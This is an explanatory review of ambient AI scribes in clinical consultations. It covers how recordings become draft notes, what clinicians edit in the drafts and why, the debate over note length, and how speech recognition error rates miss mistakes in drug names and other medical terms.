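# Ambient AI scribes in clinical consultations: what clinicians need from the notes, and how output delay affects use

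## How an ambient scribe turns a consultation into a draft note

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note from it, without the clinician dictating. The clinician talks to the patient, then reads, corrects and signs the draft. Clinics in the United States, England, Canada and Singapore use these tools in ordinary practice, under the names ambient AI scribe, AI scribe, digital scribe and ambient voice technology. There is no settled taxonomy, according to *AI Scribes in Health Care*, though "digital scribe" is the older and broader term and can cover any use of speech recognition or language processing to support documentation.

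### The note and its readers

A consultation note is the clinician's written account of one meeting with a patient. Many clinicians use the SOAP format, which has four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the clinician observes or measures), Assessment (what the clinician thinks is going on) and Plan (the treatment, tests and follow-up). The signed note goes into the electronic health record (EHR), the computer system that holds the patient's file.

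The clinician who wrote a note may be its most frequent reader. In *Effective record keeping*, the Medical Defence Union, a British body that supports doctors facing complaints and claims, lists reminding the clinician what happened as the first purpose of records. Colleagues who see the patient next come second, followed by anyone who later questions the standard of care, which could include a court. The General Medical Council (GMC), the regulator of British doctors, requires records to be "clear, accurate, contemporaneous and legible". The GMC's *Annex* of extracts from its professional standards explains "contemporaneous" as at the time of the events or as soon as possible afterwards, so doctors cannot leave their notes until the end of the week.

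Patients read the notes too. Under the arrangements in NHS England's *Access to patient records through the NHS App* (2022), patients can see new entries in their general practice record, including free text, on their phones, so staff should limit abbreviations. In the United States, the payer also reads the notes. Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled people, expects the note to support the billing codes. According to CMS's *Evaluation & Management Services*, insufficient documentation accounted for 34.1% of improper payments for evaluation and management visits in the 2024 reporting period, and missing documentation for another 13.1%.

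The obvious time to write the note is while the patient is talking. Knoll, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software*, interviewed seven UK clinicians at Babylon, a company that provided video consultations. Six of them wrote during the call, because a slot typically lasts ten minutes and writing afterwards would make them late for the next patient. They said they would rather give the patient their full attention. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), one Toronto family doctor said that typing could leave mental health patients feeling unheard.

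*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine clinicians at Singapore General Hospital looked at the patient for 69.6% of the consultation with ordinary documentation and 77.1% with a scribe. The figures come from observers who sat in on 169 consultations and timed each clinician's gaze. The difference is modest, and it may overstate the scribe's effect because the clinicians were experienced users who chose their own sessions.

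### From the microphone to the signature

Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review for clinicians, describes a series of steps that commercial products broadly share. First, the microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up voices and room noise and turns them into a varying electrical signal. The device measures the size of that signal thousands of times a second, producing a string of numbers. Some products store these numbers as a recording, while others, including the in-house tool in Singapore, process the sound as it arrives and keep no audio. In both cases, the later steps work only from these numbers.

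Speech recognition software converts the digitised audio into a written transcript. The same sounds often fit more than one string of words, so the software chooses by probability, using both the sound and the language patterns in its training data. Fast or overlapping speech, background noise, unfamiliar accents and specialist vocabulary make the choice harder. In *PriMock57*, Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022) ran acted consultations through several speech recognition services. In one consultation, a doctor offered a patient with an itchy rash the antihistamine fexofenadine. Google's general-purpose service transcribed the drug's name as "fix the penalty in" and "antihistamines" as "and system means".

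The transcript also has to show who said what. Software groups the stretches of speech that seem to come from one voice, then labels each voice as clinician, patient or someone else. A mistake here changes the meaning even when every word is correct. Kuhn's examples are a clinician's question recorded as a statement by the patient, and a family illness recorded as the patient's own. Video consultations can avoid much of this because each party has a separate microphone, and Babylon's software could export the two sides as separate audio channels. When a single phone on a desk records the consultation, the software has to separate the voices by their sound.

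A language model then writes the draft. The software splits the labelled transcript into small units and represents them as numbers. The model predicts a likely next piece of text, appends it, and repeats this until it reaches a stopping point. It also receives instructions, usually as a template that fixes the headings, order and style. In Singapore, the clinicians wrote their own templates and could add sample notes for the model to follow. Babylon's 2022 system had no such instructions. Its developers took a general summarising model and trained it further on 10,000 of the company's transcripts and notes, so the form of a note came from those examples.

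The model writes a note by predicting what text comes next, which favours text that reads well, whether or not it is true. One of the early models in the PriMock57 tests drafted a note for a patient with a swollen elbow that recorded the swelling and, a few words later, "no swelling". Current models are far stronger, but they still write this way.

Finally, the clinician checks the draft against memory, edits it and signs it. Kuhn states that whoever signs remains responsible for the content. In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England tells organisations to make sure users review and approve any output before further action.

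Early losses matter so much because the language model comes later in the sequence and can't go back to the sound. If it receives "fix the penalty in", it may have enough context to guess the drug, since the patient itches and the doctor has just offered something stronger. But several antihistamines would fit, and a wrong one would read just as smoothly in the draft. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) used the same acted consultations to test whether language models can repair recognition errors. Any such repair is an inference from the surrounding words.

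Recovering information that was lost or misheard requires a source outside the chain. Some products can draw on the existing health record, where a medication list might confirm the name of a drug the patient already takes, but probably not one the doctor has just proposed. Otherwise the correction falls to the clinician, the only participant in the process who was in the room. Not every early error reaches the note. Kuhn summarises a simulated test of five products by Anderson and colleagues, in which 19.5% of transcript errors did. Presumably the rest were in passages the draft left out, or the context made the meaning clear. Information that never entered the transcript cannot be recovered from context in this way.

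### A hearing problem, spoken and written

PriMock57, the source of the garbled antihistamine, is a public set of 57 mock primary care consultations. Babylon made it because privacy rules prevent researchers from using almost all real recordings. Seven clinicians saw 57 actors between them by video, and each actor had studied a case card listing symptoms, medical history and medicines. The clinicians kept roughly to their usual ten minutes and wrote a SOAP note at the end. The consultations averaged just over nine minutes and 1,489 words. Actors working from a card probably give a tidier history than real patients do, but the set is very useful because researchers can compare the recording, a human transcript and the clinician's own note.

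Knoll and colleagues reproduce the opening of one of these consultations, about a hearing problem, beside the note the clinician wrote, which is about seventy words long.

| Said in the consultation | Written in the note | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't really hear as well as I used to" | "difficulty hearing left ear" | Shortened, with a side added |
| "about six weeks" | "for 6 weeks" | Shortened; the "about" has gone |
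| "a ringing in my left ear" | "tinnitus" | Translated into the medical term |
| "a bit sick or a bit dizzy" | "slight nausea/ dizziness" | Partly translated |
| "it only lasted a couple of days" | "resolved spontaneously" | Translated, with an inference |
| Nothing in the printed lines | "Looks well, not in pain" | Added by the clinician |

Some of the changes only shorten what was said. The note omits the patient's hesitations and opens with "Hx", short for history. It also uses the medical term "tinnitus" in place of the patient's everyday words.

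Other changes carry more risk. In the printed lines, the patient places the ringing in the left ear but never says which ear hears badly. The clinician may have asked later in the call, or may have reasonably inferred it from the ringing. If a language model wrote the same words, a reader of the note could not tell a sound inference from an invention. The patient also mentioned an earlier episode, about a year ago, that lasted a couple of days. The note omits the date and duration and adds that the problem went away without treatment, a clinical claim the patient does not make in those lines.

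The rest of the note follows the SOAP order under British abbreviations. "Ex" (examination) is the Objective part, and "Looks well" is a judgement the clinician could make from the video picture. Clinicians don't need to say this aloud in a normal consultation, and a microphone cannot capture it otherwise. "Imp" (impression) is the Assessment, which here is to rule out impacted wax first. A scribe could draft that line faithfully only if the clinician had said it aloud, perhaps while explaining the next step to the patient. "Pln" (plan) is a face-to-face appointment in five days to examine the ear. The version of the note in the PriMock57 paper adds that the patient understands the plan and is happy with it, which is much more useful to someone later investigating a complaint than to the next doctor.

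Knoll and colleagues conclude that writing such a note involves translation as well as summary, because the note contains medical terms and inferred statements that are not in the transcript.

### Dictation, human scribes and software

When clinicians dictate, they translate the patient's words into clinical terms themselves. A doctor says "tinnitus" and "resolved spontaneously" into a microphone, in the order the note requires, and speech recognition or a typist only has to transcribe the words. An ambient scribe starts from the patient's word, "ringing", and has to compose the note as well as transcribe the conversation.

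A human scribe also composes the note, either in the room or remotely. Huang and colleagues list the usual drawbacks as high cost, training, staff turnover, and difficulty matching a doctor's preferred terms and following the nuances of complex visits. Human and software scribes can look identical to the patient. *Comparative effectiveness of ambient documentation tools in primary care* (Moura, Mishuris and colleagues, 2026) compared three services at Mass General Brigham, a large American health system. One recorded the visit on a tablet and sent the audio to a remote human scribe, who wrote the draft. The other two relied mainly on AI to write it.

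The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes Morey and colleagues' comparison of software with human scribes across 710 emergency department visits. When software wrote the draft, note quality was similar for adults and lower for children, and physicians typed more of the note themselves.

Ambient scribes also differ in how the draft reaches the record. An integrated scribe works inside the EHR and places its text there. A stand-alone scribe runs as a separate application, often on a phone, and the clinician copies the text across. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, 2026) covers both kinds in the English Midlands and describes copying in both directions, with one hospital clinician pasting the patient's history, medicines and test results from the EHR into the scribe. Copying by hand risks putting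 text in the wrong file, which is one reason NHS England treats integration as essential.

Clinicians in the Midlands who already knew the stand-alone tool generally preferred it, partly because they could adjust its templates themselves, whereas changes to the integrated tool had to wait for the supplier to validate them. A stand-alone tool can also become integrated, as one at Mass General Brigham did when it later gained an EHR connection.

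Products differ in when the text appears. Most write the note once, from the whole transcript, after the clinician stops recording. The end-of-visit delay is the time from the end of recording until the draft arrives. It was usually 10 to 30 seconds for the Singapore tool and several hours for the remote human scribe in Boston. A few products build the note on screen during the conversation. For these, the relevant measure is the live delay, the time between someone saying something and it appearing in the note. Of the six products that Huang and colleagues found among their Toronto doctors, five wrote the note afterwards and one wrote it live.

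## What clinicians want from a note and what they change in drafts

Most scribes deliver the draft after the consultation, but the clinicians Knoll and colleagues interviewed at Babylon mostly wrote their notes during it. Before the company had designed any interface for its software, a researcher interviewed five general practitioners (GPs) and two advanced nurse practitioners for an hour each, asking what makes a good note, how they write one and whether the writing affects their decisions. Their accounts show that a note can be useful to the person writing it well before anyone reads it, although a sample of seven people at one video service is too limited to establish how common the habit is.

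### Five ways of writing a note

The researchers sorted the note-taking habits they heard about into five types. Touch-typers write the note in full while the patient talks. Sketchers type a few prompts into the fields of the note and expand them after the call. Doodlers use the same fields as scratch space, for information they may move elsewhere in the note or leave out. Memorisers keep their attention on the patient and write almost everything afterwards. Pen-and-paper users avoid the keyboard because they worry that a patient who hears typing will feel ignored. A clinician could belong to more than one type. About 90% of the clinicians in the later rounds of research were touch-typers, sketchers or doodlers.

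A draft that arrives after the call therefore suits some clinicians better than others. Memorisers receive it when they would have started writing. Sketchers and doodlers who stop typing lose the reminders they used to have on screen during the conversation.

Several of the seven clinicians had already found ways to type less. Two used text expanders, which replace a short keyword with a prewritten passage. Three pasted from templates they had written themselves, and one dictated action plans. All seven reread the note before closing the consultation, to correct spelling, reorder the text and fill in placeholders. So clinicians were already reviewing notes before ambient scribes arrived, though they had written those notes themselves.

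Two of the seven said that writing helped them organise their thoughts and work towards a plan. The other five saw it as record-keeping, an administrative task that took time from patients. Later studies contain the same split. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of 535 consultations with twelve GPs in the Netherlands, about half of them from a period when the GPs had a scribe. Some GPs said the tool helped them think in a more structured way. One said that summarising was part of their clinical reasoning and that a scribe could take it away, a concern that even a perfect draft would not address.

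The Babylon clinicians also described two kinds of consultation that they expected software to handle badly. One involves a patient who seems to be withholding information or exaggerating symptoms. Six of the seven found these notes hard to write because Babylon's patients could read them. The note has to justify the clinician's decision to a later reader without starting an argument with the patient. A scribe is unlikely to help much, because it works from what people say and few clinicians would voice doubts about a patient's account in front of them. The draft will tend to take that account at face value, leaving the clinician to add any doubts tactfully.

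The other involves a patient who brings several problems to one appointment. Two of the clinicians tried to discourage this, but all seven would deal with the extra problems if time allowed, and five gave each problem its own paragraph. This happens often enough to matter. Before the Dutch GPs had a scribe, the observers recorded 333 complaints in 264 consultations. Software has to work out which symptom belongs to which problem, even if the patient returns to the first problem while discussing the second.

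Current tools are uneven at separating a patient's problems. The Dutch GPs said that summaries tended to be worse when a patient had several complaints, and the version built into the health record could not produce a separate summary for each. Others in the same study found that the tool sometimes separated complaints well. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (Shah, Crowell and colleagues, 2025), one of the 22 Stanford physicians interviewed said the scribe had grouped information by problem poorly at first and a little better after updates.

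### Brief notes and full letters

The seven clinicians at Babylon worked for one service and wrote one kind of note. Cresswell's evaluation in the English Midlands covered both general practice and hospital clinics, so it shows how far the needs of the two settings differ. The local health system piloted an integrated scribe from May to September 2025. The researchers interviewed 45 people: 19 in a scoping phase, mainly managers, hospital consultants, GPs and suppliers, and 26 in the pilot phase, including the medical secretaries who handle letters and referrals. They interviewed pilot users before the pilot started and again about a month later. They also spent 16 hours observing 29 consultations in two general practices, a diabetes clinic and a children's clinic. Some participants had used a second, stand-alone scribe, which makes it hard to attribute every complaint to one product.

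GPs in the study typed brief notes during short consultations, and most were good at it. One said that less experienced colleagues write paragraphs, while more experienced doctors write a line or two. Hospital clinicians generally wanted more detail, so a single default style is unlikely to suit both groups. Much of the hospital clinicians' writing took the form of letters, and one described dictating a letter as remembering the case and then distilling it into a narrative.

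Reading time was a particular problem for GPs. One complained that reading the scribe's note of a patient's last consultation took five minutes, compared with 20 seconds for their own brief notes. This was a frustrated user's estimate, and nobody timed it. A plausible explanation is that two lines can be enough to remind the doctor who wrote them of the rest of the consultation. The extra reading time comes at the patient's next visit, so a study that times only the writing of notes would miss it.

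A few users said the summaries did not help them remember the consultation at all. "I need to be triggered by the letter," said one hospital clinician, who was unsure that a letter written by AI would do that. This matters a good deal if clinicians are the most frequent readers of their own notes. But the evidence is a handful of remarks made within weeks of starting to use the scribe, and no one in the study tested what clinicians could remember.

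Others found the text generic and missed their own voice in it. *Listening to the note* (Van Tiem, Cramer and Iverson, 2026) reports the same loss among 24 clinicians at the University of Iowa, and its interviews help explain why they mind. They used their notes to show expertise, to manage what colleagues and supervisors thought of them, and to convey sensitive findings, and generic text may do none of this even when it is accurate.

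Before the Midlands pilot, several GPs and consultants said they needed notes detailed enough to protect them if a patient brought a case. Afterwards, several of them named the scribe's ability to capture such detail as a benefit. GPs could therefore want the extra detail for legal protection even though it slows them down at the next appointment.

### What changes between draft and signature

Many of the Midlands clinicians said they spent a lot of time between consultations cutting detail, rearranging summaries and adding what the scribe had missed. Comparing drafts with signed notes shows these edits more exactly, and most of the research that does this comes from one health system, the University of California, Irvine. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, drafted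 by two commercial scribes. A program compared the 314 sections that had both a draft and a final version word by word and found 1,804 changes: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions.

Eight coders then reviewed the changes in context. They treated each run of sentences containing an edit as one unit and labelled each of the 713 units by the kind of content that had changed. A unit could have several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

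| What the edit concerned | Share of edit units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | Deleted "EEG not done" |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" became "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "one pump" of an epilepsy drug became "500 mg" |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 18.9% | Added an earlier visit to a kidney specialist |
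| Social context | 17.8% | Added "lives with spouse" |
| Name and personal details | 8.8% | Corrected a misspelled name |
| Everyday or technical wording | 7.2% | "pain" became "myalgia" |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% | "right arm" became "R arm" |
| Certainty | 4.1% | "due to" became "likely due to" |
| Politeness and rapport | 3.1% | Added "It was a pleasure to see" the patient |

These figures are shares of edits in notes that clinicians had edited, so the first row does not mean that 40% of drafts got a test wrong. The coders labelled each edit by its subject, not its motive. Deleting a repeated sentence about a blood test counts as an edit about tests, even if the sentence was true. The researchers had no recordings, so they could not check whether the draft or the doctor was right. Agreement between the coders was moderate (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance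 would produce). Even so, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is wide. Clinicians mostly changed clinical content, and much less often changed words for tone or terminology.

In many edits, clinicians adapted general statements to their specialty. A hand surgeon replaced a broad description with measurements for individual fingers. Cardiologists specified what the patient could do before breathlessness or chest symptoms came on. Clinicians also reorganized notes by turning long paragraphs into numbered plans and moving surgical history into its own section.

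*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compares the vocabulary of AI drafts with that of the notes clinicians finalised. It found that the density of both everyday and clinical terms fell after editing. Clinicians mainly deleted, merged and reorganised text rather than replacing patients' words with medical ones, though they selectively added some clinical terms. A small group changed very little and another edited heavily, so the average amount of editing describes few users.

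Studies differ on how often clinicians edit drafts. At Irvine, an earlier analysis by the same group found that clinicians edited most notes before signing, most heavily in the assessment and plan, and that final notes were modestly shorter than the drafts. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that clinicians in an outpatient trial accepted 58% of drafts unchanged. Differences in product and specialty may explain some of the gap. An unchanged draft is also ambiguous evidence of quality, since the clinician may have been satisfied with it or may have had no time to edit it.

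### Why clinicians change the draft

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Half worked in primary care and half in other specialties, and all used Abridge, an integrated commercial scribe. The interviewers showed them examples of real edits and asked about the reasons for such changes.

Twenty-six of the 30 talked about making the note professional and quick to review. Twenty-five wanted the precision their specialty expects, and 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidential standards. Seventeen mentioned correcting errors to protect the accuracy of the record, 11 of them in primary care. The counts suggest that a draft with no factual errors would still need work. They don't show that accuracy matters least, because they record who raised a theme, not how much it mattered to them, and the examples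 prompted people to discuss particular kinds of edit.

Much of that work serves readers outside the consulting room. A neurosurgeon explained that an insurer may refuse an operation unless the history records a certain number of weeks of physical therapy or other conservative treatment. An oncology clinician said that billing required the note to list the consent discussion in far more detail than anyone would naturally use with a patient. A scribe could summarise either conversation accurately and still leave out details needed for insurance approval or billing.

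Specialists also complained that the reasoning in the drafts was too generalist. One said the text "sounded like an internal medicine doctor". Rheumatologists found that drafts often did not record whether disease activity was low, moderate or high, and reduced a discussion of specific side effects to a mention of "risks". A clinician working in psychiatry called the assessments "severely lacking", because the job involves inferring what patients mean from what they say.

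Several clinicians said that drafts sounded too certain. One would say "possibly" during the visit, then find the diagnosis stated as fact in the draft. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. Doctors call this hedging, and it also makes notes more accurate. A colleague who reads "due to diabetes" rather than "likely due to diabetes" may stop looking for another cause.

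Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, looked for this pattern in 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections from the University of California. They compiled 536 hedging terms, such as "maybe" and "likely", and labelled each as making a statement more certain, less certain or neither. Their main comparison used only passages that clinicians had reworded, excluding sentences they had deleted or written from scratch.

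Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make the text more tentative when they reword it. The reworded passages contained 6,990 hedging terms before editing and 10,381 after. In 4,803 sections, clinicians added hedging to reworded passages that had none, and in 3,135 they removed all of it. Of the 6,568 sections where the hedging terms changed, 52% moved towards uncertainty and 38% towards certainty.

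The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears from the totals. Clinicians also made the reworded passages longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. Based on those averages, the rate of hedging terms barely changed, from about 2.9 per hundred words before editing to 3.0 after. The list of terms is also very broad. The most common substitution was "possibly" for "likely", but eight of the ten most common involved "or" or "if", which often have little to do with diagnostic doubt. Nearly 90% of sections had no hedging edit of this kind.

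Clinicians seem to adjust certainty in both directions, and the interviews seem to be better evidence of overconfident drafts than the word counts are. Dermatologists and rheumatologists shifted their notes furthest towards uncertainty, while endocrinologists and urologists on average shifted theirs towards certainty. Making every scribe hedge more would probably create extra work for endocrinologists.

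### Whether a longer note is a better one

Clinicians disagree most openly about note length. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) followed 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania who began using a scribe. The total length of their notes rose by 20.6%, from about 203,000 characters a week to 244,000, or by 15.5% after adjustment for workload, specialty and other differences. Their average agreement that they could record as much detail as they wanted rose from 3.28 to 4.84 on a seven-point scale.

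Other clinicians also welcomed the fuller record. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2025) spoke to 17 primary care physicians in Toronto for *Physicians’ Lived Experiences with AI Scribes*. One said the scribe left "a much better record of what actually transpired". A clinician whose online comments appear in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* shortened the history when it ran long, but preferred removing extra information to overlooking something important. Another said patients appreciated the detail when they read their notes.

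Clinicians object just as firmly to wordy drafts. In the Stanford interviews, 15 of the 18 comments that Shah and colleagues coded under length were negative, usually because the history was too wordy. One of the Toronto doctors said that the complete note was "just not as nice when I go back and read it". Stanford's physicians were using a product from late 2023 and early 2024, and scribes have improved a lot since, but clinicians at Irvine still called a different product's drafts "too wordy and paragraphy" in early 2026. Critics of long records call this "note bloat", meaning extra text that adds nothing useful.

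The best argument for a long draft is that a clinician can delete an unnecessary sentence in a moment, but can restore a missing one only if they notice the gap. This assumes that longer drafts leave less out and that clinicians delete the unnecessary text. If they don't delete it, whoever opens the record next will find it harder to tell what matters.

The Dutch study is a useful test of that assumption because van Linschoten and colleagues counted clinical details as well as words. The table compares notes from the period with the scribe to notes from the period before it, and lists each part of the SOAP note beside the kinds of detail that usually belong there.

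| Part of the note | Change in words | Change in relevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 15% more | 12% more about the complaint, such as site and onset; no clear change in context, such as family history |
| Objective | 13% fewer, possibly by chance | 20% fewer examination findings and measurements |
| Assessment | 19% more | No clear change in diagnoses |
| Plan | 57% more | 18% more, such as prescriptions, referrals and advice on when to return |

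The plan grew most, and its length rose far more than its content, with roughly a third more words per item. The assessment also grew but contained no more diagnoses. The scribe did better on the history, where words and details rose by almost the same proportion. Examination findings matter clinically, but the notes contained fewer of them, largely because GPs did not say them aloud, even though they could add them by hand.

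A single researcher did the count, and the study was not blinded. The count also leaves out explanation, so a plan that explains why the doctor chose a drug scores the same as one that only names it. Some of the added text may well be useful to a patient or a colleague, but the figures still make it difficult to treat length as a sign of completeness.

Clinicians at Iowa found some sections of the notes too long, such as the history, and others not detailed enough, such as the assessment and plan. One Pennsylvania clinician said that the scribe sometimes reduced a long conversation to one or two short sentences, which was too little for legal purposes. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that when Reddy and colleagues compared AI and human notes in primary care, the AI notes scored lower in all ten areas of quality, with the largest gaps in thoroughness, organisation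 and usefulness.

Notes can also be shorter with a scribe. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* followed 100 clinicians and found that notes were 690 characters shorter with a scribe, after adjusting for how ill the patients were and other differences. Preiksaitis and colleagues also found shorter emergency notes, which *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* interprets as a sign that either efficiency improved or relevant content was lost.

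Differences in the notes that scribes replaced probably explain part of the disagreement. Emergency notes written without a scribe averaged about 11,000 characters, well over a thousand words, while the Babylon note about a hearing problem was about seventy words long. Long notes were not necessarily written carefully. Before they used a scribe, clinicians in Pennsylvania typed only 11.2% of the characters in their notes, and the rest came from sources such as dictation and copied text. A scribe may therefore shorten notes that contained a lot of pasted text, but it will almost certainly lengthen a GP's two-line note.

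### What templates and prompts can fix

Clinicians' edits aren't only a matter of taste, so better instructions to the software may not be enough to prevent them. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries of hospital stays, separates "global" edits, which most clinicians would make given the same draft and patient records, from edits that other clinicians are less likely to share. These summaries come from written records instead of conversations, but the distinction also applies to scribe notes. A shared template can handle a preference that a whole specialty holds, while a personal preference needs a setting that the individual clinician controls.

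Templates can help with a note's form. Many of the Dutch GPs found it very useful to switch between templates, for instance to refine the medical terminology. A template can specify a numbered plan, a separate heading for surgical history or the inclusion of disease activity in a rheumatology draft. Suppliers can also change the default style for everyone. At Stanford, several physicians liked an update that made the language more formal and medical, but clinicians at Pennsylvania criticised one product both for using lay terms and for sounding "too formal/professorial". No default will please both groups, which is why clinicians at Irvine asked for controls over length and content, and for a way to tell the software to rewrite a passage.

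Personalising prompts takes effort, and the results are uncertain. In a palliative care pilot described in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, trainee doctors reviewed each draft and then edited the prompt to suit their preferences before the next visit. The notes did not improve consistently in organisation, accuracy or usefulness. The pilot was too small and short to be conclusive, but it suggests that a few rounds of adjustment may not produce the note a doctor wants.

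For some visits, a clinician's existing template works better than a scribe. One of the Toronto physicians had built templates for predictable appointments and could finish the note with a few clicks, so recording the visit and correcting a draft would only have added work. Clinicians at Iowa also saw limited benefit in inpatient and procedure-heavy settings, where documentation was already highly standardised.

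Instructions also cannot supply everything a clinician needs from a note. A surgeon's template can include a line for weeks of physical therapy, but if nobody mentioned the number and the software cannot find it in the record, the line should stay empty. A prompt can instruct the software to keep the word "possibly" when the doctor says it, but cannot provide the doctor's view of how likely a diagnosis is if the doctor has not stated it. Clinicians who think by writing would also miss the chance to work through the case that way, even if the draft matched their style exactly.

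Organisations have reasons to limit customisation too. In the Midlands, clinicians kept wanting to adjust the integrated scribe's prompts. A supplier said the health organisation told them it had not signed off on what the tool would put in their letters. Each template also had to work across several settings, so even small changes had to wait for the supplier. One manager's ideal was two or three approved templates for each specialty, with limited room for clinicians to edit them. The study does not report a trial of this arrangement.

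## How spoken words become medical terms

Each clinical term in a draft depends on two separate tasks. Speech recognition has to transcribe words such as "fexofenadine" correctly, and the language model has to turn everyday phrases such as "a ringing in my left ear" into clinical terms such as "tinnitus". Clinicians see only the finished draft, so they tend to judge the two tasks together, but the failures have different consequences. If a word is transcribed incorrectly, the original is lost before the language model starts writing, and no template can fix it. An everyday phrase left untranslated makes the note clumsy but still true.

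### Everyday words and clinical terms

In 2022, Knoll and colleagues showed five Babylon GPs video mock-ups of a note-writing tool. The GPs feared that it might only transcribe speech, returning lay language instead of medical terms.

Users of current tools still report that drafts keep everyday wording where a medical term is needed, though this is one complaint among many. In the interviews at Irvine in early 2026, one specialist told Guo and colleagues that after a question about black stool, the draft repeated "black stool" when it should have read "patient denies melena". Others had to reword the plain descriptions they gave aloud while examining someone. Such changes made up only a small share of the edits that Guo and colleagues labelled. One clinician preferred plain wording in the summary that patients take home.

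Melena is black, tarry stool caused by bleeding, usually high in the gut. A patient who has had no black stool has had no melena, so the specialist's version is safe. The same translation is risky when the patient reports black stool, because iron tablets also turn stool black. If tablets were the cause, a draft that says "melena" would record bleeding that nobody had found.

A term more specific than the patient's words is probably harder to catch than a lay phrase, because it looks like good clinical writing. The Irvine clinicians described related problems, with some drafts turning a keyword into a separate diagnosis and one presenting the clinician's diagnosis as if the patient had said it. Drafts could also be too vague. One clinician gave the example of a "fractured wrist" with no mention of the exact site or the type of surgery.

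### What word error rate measures

Researchers usually measure the hearing with word error rate (WER). They compare the software's transcript with one made by a person, and count the words that the software replaced (S, for substitutions), left out (D, deletions) or added (I, insertions). They then divide the total by N, the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a doctor says, "I'd like you to take one naproxen tablet twice a day with food, and come back in two weeks' time." If the software drops "naproxen" from this 20-word sentence, the error rate is 1/20, or 5%, and the reader can't tell which tablet to take. If it drops "I'd like you to" instead, the rate is 4/20, or 20%, but the reader still has all the instructions. In a consultation of about 1,500 words, the missing drug name adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate.

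In *MedWER*, Behling (2026) proposes a second score that covers only medical terms, using a fixed list of 19,373 entries for drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. These terms make up 2.70% of the words on the doctors' side of the PriMock57 mock consultations. Software could therefore get every one of them wrong, transcribe everything else correctly and still have a word error rate of about 3%.

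In Behling's tests, a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, had an error rate of 19.1% on all words in the mock consultations and 23.4% on medical terms. MedASR, a model trained on doctors' dictation, did far worse on all words (42.8%) but about as well on medical terms (24.5%). The list of medical terms is imperfect, since it includes "water" and "pain" wherever they occur, but the MedASR result shows that the overall error rate can be a misleading measure of accuracy on medical terms.

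Even a score for medical terms would miss some dangerous errors. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) give the example of "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding", where the only wrong word is an ordinary one. They asked two clinicians to compare 298 faulty transcriptions of patients' speech with the correct versions and judge whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate and similar scores predicted the clinicians' judgments poorly. Scores that compare meaning were somewhat better but still unreliable. The clinicians agreed on only 79% of cases before discussing them, so no automatic score could have matched both clinicians on every case.

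### Drug names

Included Health, an American telehealth company that built its own scribe, tested several OpenAI models on 32 of the PriMock57 consultations. In *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden*, Morse, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) report a word error rate of 0.26 for Whisper, which fell to 0.21 when they prompted it with 200 key terms. Two newer models, GPT-4o mini transcribe and GPT-4o transcribe, had higher error rates of 0.29 and 0.31, although both had beaten Whisper on OpenAI's own benchmarks.

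These were the models available in early 2025. The prompt had an advantage because its terms came from other transcripts in the same dataset. The test also provides little evidence about drug names. Medical terms are such a small share of the conversation that an improvement of five percentage points probably includes corrections to many ordinary words, even though one garbled drug name can count as several errors.

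Newer models do better on these consultations. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Text Models for Long-Form Medical Dialogue*, a comparison by the software company Omi Health, also uses PriMock57, and its 2026 update gives ElevenLabs Scribe v2 a word error rate of 9.72%. Some of the difference from the Included Health figures may come from how each company prepared the audio and scored the transcripts. Omi Health reports that MedASR had an error rate of 49.66% on Omi Health's own list of 179 medical terms, twice Behling's figure for the same consultations.

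The most direct recent evidence on drug names comes from dictation. Appen's *Medical Speech-to-Text Benchmark* (2026) tested seven current speech recognition services on 1,413 real recordings of doctors dictating, which contained 30,017 checked clinical terms and values. The services got between 66.7% and 83.4% of these right. Even the best service for medicines got only 83.0% of them right, missing about one in six.

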